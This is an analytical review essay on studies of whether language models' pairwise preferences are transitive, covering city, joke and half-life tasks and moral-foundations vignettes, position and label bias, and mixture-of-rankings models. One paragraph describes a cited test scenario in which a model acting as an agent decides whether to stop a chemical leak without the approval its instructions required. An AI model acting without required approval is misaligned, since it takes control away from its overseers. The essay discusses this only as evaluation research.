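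The specific task matters more than whether it is factual. All seven models had a larger excess on moral dilemmas than on jokes, and all six models with figures for both half-lives and cities had a larger excess on half-lives. Five of those six also had a larger excess on half-lives than on jokes, even though half-lives have correct answers.

### What fixing the order leaves in

The excess was positive in all eight conditions, so Chawla and colleagues conclude that wording and order cannot explain the violations. Holding the wording constant does rule out that a model merely ranks the items differently under each wording. But position bias cannot cancel out when the order is also held constant, because within a condition the item that comes earlier in the data set is either always shown first or always shown second.

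Suppose a model scores x, y and z one unit of log odds apart, with x highest, and adds 1.5 to the score of whichever item it sees first. If the data set lists the items as z, y, x and each prompt presents them in that order, the model will choose z over y, y over x, and x over z, each 62% of the time. This is a majority cycle, even though the model has a single ranking and a constant bias. Pooling both presentation orders gives x over y 65% of the time, y over z 65% and x over z 80%, which satisfies strong transitivity.

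The researchers' main test pools the two orders, so a constant position bias should not affect it, and it also rejected the null model in nearly all cases. But it pools the wordings too, so a model with a constant position bias and a ranking that shifts with the wording could fail both tests. Testing each wording separately, with the two orders pooled, would address both problems.

Position bias probably isn't the whole explanation. The cities are listed from largest to smallest, so a model that knew their populations and had a constant bias would violate strong transitivity in only one of the two orders. All the models had some excess violations in both orders, though most also made mistakes about the populations.

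The letters used to label the items can also bias the results. In the published algorithm, the program draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model tends to pick some letters over others, the same item benefits each time. Suppose A is above B and B is above C, each by one unit of log odds, and the letters add one unit in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The model will choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, but A over C only 73% of the time, which is 15 points lower. Chawla and colleagues suggest repeating the test with fixed labels but did not do so. Drawing new letters for every question would be simpler.

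### One ranking with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues write that no single ranking with noise can explain their data. That conclusion follows only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, as in the standard models that Cattelan reviews in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012).

A Thurstonian model with unequal variances can break strong transitivity and keep its ranking, and the resulting deficit can be large. Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Then

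P(12) = Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00

P(23) = Φ(1/√4.01) ≈ 0.69

P(13) = Φ(2/√4.01) ≈ 0.84.

Strong transitivity requires P(13) to be close to 1, so the deficit is about 16 points, larger than any average in the table. Option 3's score varies so much that it sometimes beats either of the others. Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities whose variances can differ between options, so a violation of strong transitivity does not contradict those utilities.

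*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that Thurstone's model with general variances always satisfies an intermediate condition called moderate transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. The example satisfies this condition because 84% is more than 69%. Testing moderate transitivity on the language models' choices would therefore show whether unequal variances could be enough to explain them. Chawla and colleagues' second statistic does not test this condition, because it measures departures from a stricter rule that Bradley–Terry choosers satisfy.

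People break strong transitivity even when a question has a correct answer. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which prison inmates picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose the largest 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. When comparing the two equal rectangles, they picked each half the time. Strong transitivity would therefore require them to choose the largest at least 85% of the time in both comparisons. The inmates may all have been judging area, but some pairs were harder to compare. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found many violations of strong transitivity in human choices but little evidence against weak transitivity.

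Differences in difficulty between pairs might also explain why the moral dilemmas produced such large deficits. Two pedestrians can differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, so some pairs differ in one respect and others in several.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, works out the conditions under which choice rates could come from hard comparisons and those under which they could come from a mixture of rankings. The table applies these conditions to five sets of rates. The third set comes from an experiment in which people chose between KitKats, M&M's and fruit snacks.

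| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | One ranking, equal noise | One ranking, some pairs harder | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | possible | possible | possible |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.84 | impossible | possible | possible |
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | impossible | possible | possible |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | impossible | possible | impossible |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | impossible | impossible | possible |

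Only the last two rows can separate hard comparisons from mixtures. Chawla and colleagues could use their choice rates to count how many of their triads resemble each row, but their published statistics do not distinguish the rows. Si found that mixtures explained the violations well in two human experiments, but those data combined answers from different people.

The term "random utility model" can also mislead here, because economists often use it more broadly than Chawla and colleagues do and let the scores of different options vary together. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* that a random utility model in this broader sense, which includes mixtures of rankings, can violate even weak transitivity.

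### How many violations are majority cycles?

A majority cycle is stronger evidence, because it rules out every model in which the higher-ranked option wins at least half the time, whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues give one example, from GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the moral dilemmas:

- It sacrifices the male athlete more often than the male executive.
- It sacrifices the male executive more often than the old woman.
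- It sacrifices the old woman much more often than the male athlete.

If these majorities are real, no ranking from most to least expendable fits all three. But the researchers describe only the third preference as strong, and the cycle disappears if either of the other two is actually reversed. They chose this triad from 19,600 as an illustration, and in a set that large, some close pairs will appear reversed by chance.

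A mixture of rankings could explain the triad only if the three majorities in the cycle add up to at most 200%. For example, if the model sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete 90% of the time, the other two majorities could average no more than 55%.

The paper doesn't report how many violations are majority cycles, and readers can't calculate the number from the deficit, which misses some cycles. Suppose the Borda order is i, j, k, but the majority choices form a cycle: j beats i, k beats j and i beats k, each 60% of the time. P(ij) and P(jk) are then both 40%, which is less than P(ik), so the deficit is zero. The formula detects a cycle when the top item loses to the bottom one, but not when both neighbouring pairs are reversed.

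A model can also violate strong transitivity much more easily than it can produce a majority cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), from which Chawla and colleagues adapted their null model, splits preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that is cyclic. The earlier example with letter labels has this form. A label effect above 0.5 in log odds violates strong transitivity, but only an effect above 2 produces a majority cycle. Between those values, the model fails the test even though its majority choices still follow a ranking.

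Chawla and colleagues report what share of triads violate strong transitivity on the city task, but their figures conflict. The main text gives an average of 5.7% for DeepSeek-R1 14B, while an appendix gives 42% for the same model, 40% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 12% for Gemma 4 31B. The appendix may use a different list of cities, since the researchers list separate model fits for it. All of these percentages include violations of any size.

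Finding no majority cycles would not prove that a model has a ranking either, because there may be too few answers to detect them. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes the failure of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis and tests whether the data can reject it. If the observed rates in a triad are all 55% in favour of the higher-ranked option, each pair needs about 420 answers to reach significance at the 5% level. Every triad must pass, so a few near-ties among 50 items could prevent a positive result even for a model with a perfect ranking.

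### A mixture of rankings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture Bradley–Terry model with up to five sets of scores, each giving its own ranking. For every answer, the model draws ranking k with probability π(k). It then tosses a fair coin with probability α(k), which allows for random answers, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores. The probability of choosing i over j is

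P(ij) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(θ(j,k) − θ(i,k))) ],

where θ(i,k) is item i's score in ranking k and the sum runs over the rankings. The fitting procedure favours a small number of rankings but can spread the weight over all five.

The effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π(k) log π(k)), summarizes the weights. It equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, three rankings have weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. The table gives the estimates for the language models. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge properly.

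| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

Gemma 4 31B has one ranking on moral dilemmas and about three on jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B has about three on moral dilemmas and one on jokes. The figures above 4 are less reliable than their narrow error ranges suggest, because the estimate cannot exceed 5 and the method was less accurate on simulated data with five rankings.

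The estimated number of rankings is only weakly related to the size of the deficits, with a rank correlation of about 0.2 across the 27 cases that have both figures. In eight cases the estimate is 1.00 even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking. OLMo 3 7B has the largest excess on the half-lives task, 7.7 points, but needs only one ranking. Position bias could cause this mismatch, because the excess comes from answers in a fixed order and the mixture was fitted to both orders together. Hard comparisons could also cause it. Either way, switching among rankings can't be the general explanation for the violations.

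The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts answers about pairs left out of the fitting. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choice rates in each group with a model fitted to the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without the coin tosses. The mixture has five times as many scores and would have predicted worse if it had only fitted noise, so the single-ranking formula misses a real pattern in the choices.

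The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues say that models have nearly one ranking on jokes and cities, but they estimate at least 1.6 effective rankings for five of seven models on jokes and more than 2 for four models on cities. A high effective number is therefore weak evidence that a model has several rankings unless the mixture also predicts its choices better than a single ranking does.

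A mixture of rankings can predict choices better than Bradley–Terry even if the language model doesn't switch between rankings. The researchers did not compare the mixture with a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, or with one in which some pairs are harder to compare. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they infer.

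Some of the inferred rankings are easy to interpret. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 4's ranking favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, much like the largest human component (a correlation of 0.68). On cities, DeepSeek-R1 puts Denver, the 19th largest city, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ranking. This looks more like uncertainty about one fact than a difference in values. It also fits Wolfram and Schein's finding in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o repeats the same mistakes when a question is reworded, but often not when a substantially different prompt draws on the same information.

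Even if a model switches among orderly rankings, its choices as a whole may not be coherent. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin before every statement to decide whether to argue as a firm Republican or an astute socialist. Each position is consistent, but they doubt that most people would call the politician rational.

### Does size or task predict the results?

Larger models tended to have smaller deficits. The rank correlation between total parameters and the excess is −0.94 on cities, −0.83 on jokes, −0.70 on half-lives and −0.59 on moral dilemmas. Greater decisiveness is less likely to explain this trend than it is to explain a falling cycle rate, because an indecisive model with one ranking and equal noise has no true deficit. But larger models may also have less position bias, which would reduce the excess in fixed-order tests.

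Seven models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the smallest, OLMo 3 7B, has the largest excess on every task. Without it, the correlation on moral dilemmas weakens to −0.35. The two largest models are also among the newest, and none of the seven has more than 35 billion parameters. Size is also ambiguous for Qwen 3.6 35B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

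Comparisons within model families give mixed results. Gemma 4 31B has a smaller excess than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B has a smaller excess than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and cities, but one more than twice as large on moral dilemmas. Training also affects the excess. DeepSeek-R1 14B is a Qwen model of the same size as Qwen 2.5 14B, retrained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Its excess is less than half that of Qwen 2.5 14B on half-lives, but about twice as large on moral dilemmas.

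The effective number of rankings is not consistently related to model size. Its rank correlation with total parameters ranges from about −0.5 on cities to 0.2 on half-lives. The task does not predict it well either, since on every task at least one model has a single ranking and another has more than three.

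## A test of whether models rank moral principles

In Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas, models chose which of two pedestrians to sacrifice. Wasson and colleagues asked more generally whether a model's moral judgements fit a ranking of principles, such as fairness above loyalty. Their study, from November 2026, tests five models on six sets of questions in both presentation orders. Using several sets lets them check whether a model keeps the same ranking from one set to the next, which transitivity within each set does not guarantee.

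The study builds on a distinction that Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out in *Nature* in 2026. Moral performance means giving acceptable answers, while moral competence means giving them for morally relevant reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Haas and colleagues consider competence likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Wasson and colleagues reason that a competent judge must be able to weigh values against each other, which requires ranking them. Cycles in a model's preferences would therefore be evidence against competence, although their absence would not prove it.

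### Principles, blocks and prompts

The seven principles come from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a small number of basic values. For each principle, the researchers used one-sentence vignettes that describe a violation. People had already rated how wrong each violation was on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. These are the vignettes in the first block:

| Principle | Violation | Human rating |
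|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike | 3.7 |
| Physical care | A boy sets traps to kill stray cats | 3.6 |
| Emotional care | A teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway | 3.4 |
| Sanctity | A drunk old man offers oral sex to anyone in a bar | 3.4 |
| Liberty | A man stops his wife leaving home or seeing others | 3.3 |
| Authority | A woman sprays graffiti on the courthouse steps | 3.3 |
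| Loyalty | A US ambassador jokes abroad about stupid Americans | 2.8 |

The six blocks run from the most severe violations to the mildest, and each contains one vignette per principle. The seven vignettes in a block form 21 pairs and 35 triads. Each model saw every pair in both presentation orders, so it answered 252 prompts, which form 12 sets of 21 choices.

The prompt asked which situation was morally worse and told the model to answer only "1" or "2". The researchers read the probabilities of the two labels from the first token of the answer instead of repeating each question and counting answers, which would have introduced sampling error. The first situation was always labeled "1" and the second "2", so the study can't separate a preference for the digit "1" from a preference for whichever situation came first.

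The models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off. Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide token probabilities.

### Three definitions of a transitive chooser

Each set of 21 probabilities either satisfies a definition or fails it:

- **Weak utility model (WUM):** There is a ranking of the principles such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked violation as worse at least half the time. This is weak stochastic transitivity, so a single majority cycle is enough to fail.
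- **High certainty model (HCM):** The same holds, but the model must follow the ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair.
- **General random utility model (G-RUM):** The probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings, as in the mixture model that Song and colleagues tested on Llama.

HCM is the strictest, and any set that satisfies it also satisfies WUM. But a set can satisfy HCM and fail G-RUM, for example if a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time but A over C only 95% of the time.

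WUM is also hard to satisfy by accident. With seven options, coin tosses would pass only 0.24% of the time.

### Results for the five models

The table shows how many of the study's 12 sets each model passed. The last column counts majority cycles among the 420 triads in all 12 sets, using the violations the study lists.

| Model | WUM | HCM | G-RUM | Majority cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 (3.3%) |
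| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 (2.4%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 (2.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 (1.0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 (0.5%) |

Only 36 of the 60 sets passed WUM, but just 39 of 2,100 triads (1.9%) were cycles. Coin tosses would have produced about 525. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contained only one cycle, so reversing a single choice in each would have turned it into a ranking. The test also counts a 50.1% preference as much as a 99% preference, and the researchers made near-ties more likely by grouping violations of similar severity.

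Even smaller differences can change a G-RUM result. In the fourth block, GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both orders and followed it at least 90% of the time in every pair, but it passed G-RUM in one order and failed in the other. All 13 sets that passed G-RUM also passed WUM, so the study found no set that a mixture of rankings could explain but a single ranking could not.

### Llama 4, block by block

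Llama 4 had the most cycles, and reversing the order changed its results in every block:

| Block | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cycle: emotional care, fairness, authority | The same cycle, and one among sanctity, emotional care and fairness |
| 2 | Cycle: emotional care, fairness, authority | Cycle: emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| 3 | Ranking, also passes HCM | Cycle: fairness, liberty, loyalty |
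| 4 | Two cycles: emotional care, authority, loyalty; physical care, fairness, liberty | Only the first of these |
| 5 | Ranking | Ranking |
| 6 | Ranking | Five cycles |

In the third block, Llama 4 followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair, but did not keep that ranking when the situations swapped places. Using only the original order would suggest that Llama 4 ranks principles in three of the six blocks, but it does so in only one when the order is reversed.

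The fifth block is the only one in which Llama 4 passed WUM both times. From worst violation to least bad, its rankings were:

- **Original order:** sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty.
- **Reversed order:** loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity.

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. They agree on only one pair, in which authority comes above emotional care. In the other 20 pairs, Llama 4 favoured the situation in the same position both times, so its choice depended on which situation came first.

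### Passing twice with opposite rankings

The same comparison works for all 14 blocks in which a model passed WUM in both orders, because each ranking gives the favoured option in all 21 pairs. The table shows how many favoured options changed with the order.

| Model | Blocks passed in both orders | Pairs that changed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4, 5 | 17, 20 |
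| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1, 4 | 20, 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 |

Reversing the order changed the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 in at most three pairs each, but it changed those of the other three models in at least 17. Position therefore decided most of these three models' choices, even though they passed the transitivity test twice.

A model that mostly chooses by position can do this if the pairs roughly follow a single list. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers chose the original order. A decisive model's ranking can also change with the order. Grok's only HCM pass came in the first block with the order reversed, where it ranked loyalty as the worst violation and liberty as the least bad. In the original order, it had put liberty first and loyalty last.

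Wasson and colleagues report that the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 blocks. A single swap by GPT-5.2 and a near-total reversal by Grok count equally in that figure, so it understates how much the models differ.

Position bias can also cause failures, since a constant bias can create a majority cycle in a model that has a ranking. One cycle may have a different cause. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had one cycle in each order, always involving the same three vignettes: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general vows never to buy American products. Reversing the order should reverse the cycle's direction if position produced it, but not if the content did. The paper's table does not show the direction, but others could check it using the probabilities the researchers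 have published.

### Does GPT-5.2 rank principles or vignettes?

GPT-5.2's rankings were stable within blocks but varied between them. Any two rankings from different blocks disagreed on one to eight of the 21 pairs. Most of the variation came from sanctity, which ranged from first to last. With sanctity excluded, no two of the ten rankings disagreed on more than three of the remaining 15 pairs, and authority and loyalty always took the last two places.

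The sanctity vignettes suggest why. GPT-5.2 ranked sanctity first or second when the violation was sex with a dead person, eating pizza off a corpse or sex with a frozen chicken. It ranked sanctity fifth or lower when someone in a bar offered sex to other adults. A person could make the same distinction without changing their principles. Each block has only one vignette per principle, so a different ranking could mean that the model has reordered its principles or that it is responding to a different example.

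Differences in severity cause a similar problem. Loyalty came last in four of the five models' average rankings and last or close to last in most of the separate rankings, but people had rated the loyalty vignette as the mildest in every block. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings within a block ranges from 0.9 to 1.4 points. A model could therefore put loyalty last because the loyalty vignettes are mild.

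Models might not share these ratings, and Wasson and colleagues did not ask their five models for any. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate a set of 116 such vignettes. Their ratings put the foundations in roughly the same order as people's ratings did, but they judged disloyalty less harshly. For most developers, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Blocks that match violations by human ratings may therefore match them less well for newer models. A direct test would use several vignettes per principle, matched on the model's own ratings, and check whether the ranking stays the same when the vignettes change.

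A model's ranking can also change with the method used to measure it. *Virtue Semantics* used several methods to measure how much Llama 3, Gemini and GPT-4 valued different virtues, and found at least some inconsistency between the results for every model.

### What averaging hides and what it might recover

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. After averaging, four of the five models passed both WUM and G-RUM, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed G-RUM after averaging even though it had failed that test in all 12 separate sets. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact because the average has a structure that the separate sets lack.

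They write that the average rankings matched none of the separate ones. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking matches its fourth-block ranking in both orders.

Averaging had the opposite effect on Llama 4. Its average choices contained 11 cycles among 35 triads, more than expected from coin tosses and more than twice as many as in any separate set. Opposite preferences in the two orders probably cancelled out and left many pairs close to 50–50, where tiny differences decide which principle counts as preferred.

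The analysis averages over blocks and presentation orders together, but the two should be kept separate. Averaging over blocks mixes different vignettes and can create a ranking of principles that the model never applies. Averaging over the two orders of the same pair can remove position bias and recover a real preference. Gemini's average ranking could therefore reflect weak preferences that position bias masked in the separate sets. Averaging over orders within each block would test this, but the paper does not report those results.

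### How people did on a similar test

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) gave people a similar test in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. The data from all 28 participants were consistent with both WUM and G-RUM, but the version that allows few errors did poorly. According to Wasson and colleagues, most participants also ranked physical care first and loyalty last.

This doesn't show that people are more transitive than models. The human test had to estimate probabilities from repeated choices and allow for chance, so small departures from transitivity could still pass. The model test used exact probabilities and counted every departure as a violation. The human analysis also pooled answers across items, so it is closer to the models' averaged results, on which four of five models also passed. GPT-5.2 may even have been more decisive than people, since it met the 90% standard in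 half its sets.

People's moral judgements can also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy et al., 2024) found that people's preferences between two ways of killing one person to save others could reverse when the type of task changed. Evidence on presentation order is less clear. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), order significantly affected the judgements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but not those of people who had done the same task. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether order effects are generally larger in models.

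### Newer and larger models

The two oldest models in the study, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in the first half of 2025 and had the most cycles. The other three came out late that year and had fewer. This agrees with the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, but the study includes only one model per developer, so it doesn't compare sizes or generations of the same family. OpenAI, Google and xAI also don't publish the sizes of their models.

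This test also doesn't show that Llama has become less transitive. Llama 2 and 3 rarely failed in Song and colleagues' earlier test, whereas Llama 4 failed WUM in eight of the 12 sets in this one. But the earlier test used five gambles instead of seven vignettes, pooled the two orders, and counted a failure only when the evidence was substantial.

Wasson and colleagues also used only one wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested how much wording matters in nine models, several of them newer. Each model acted as an agent facing a choice, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without the approval its instructions required. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, raised the stakes in five steps, and collected 100 answers for each combination. As the stakes rise, a coherent agent may change its decision, but it should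 not keep switching back and forth. Libert and colleagues present this condition as an adaptation of transitivity to single choices.

Models mostly met that condition, clearly departing from it in only five of 27 combinations of model and scenario. Their choices were much less stable under rewording. At one level of stakes, changing the paraphrase moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, below the much older Llama 3.3, although three scenarios are too few to rank models reliably.

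### What follows for moral competence

Wasson and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5.2 came close to the structure that moral competence requires, and that evaluators should check that a model has this structure before asking whether its values match human ones. Their evidence supports the second point well, because for Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, changing the presentation order can almost reverse the measured moral ranking.

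Position bias gives less support to the idea that these models can't weigh moral values, because a model may recognize which option is better and still let position influence its answer. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. Position therefore affected its choices even when it was able to find the flaw. However, that task has a correct answer, unlike most of the moral comparisons.

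*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that earlier papers overstated the evidence against models' moral reasoning. When frontier models wrote rubrics for analysing moral cases, they included 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people. This is evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but it does not show how they would rank those considerations.

Testing the models with reasoning turned off further limits the conclusion. Tak and colleagues consider it ungrounded to use non-reasoning models in economic settings, because such models often violate basic axioms of rational choice. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would also make moral choices more transitive. Testing this would require repeated written answers.
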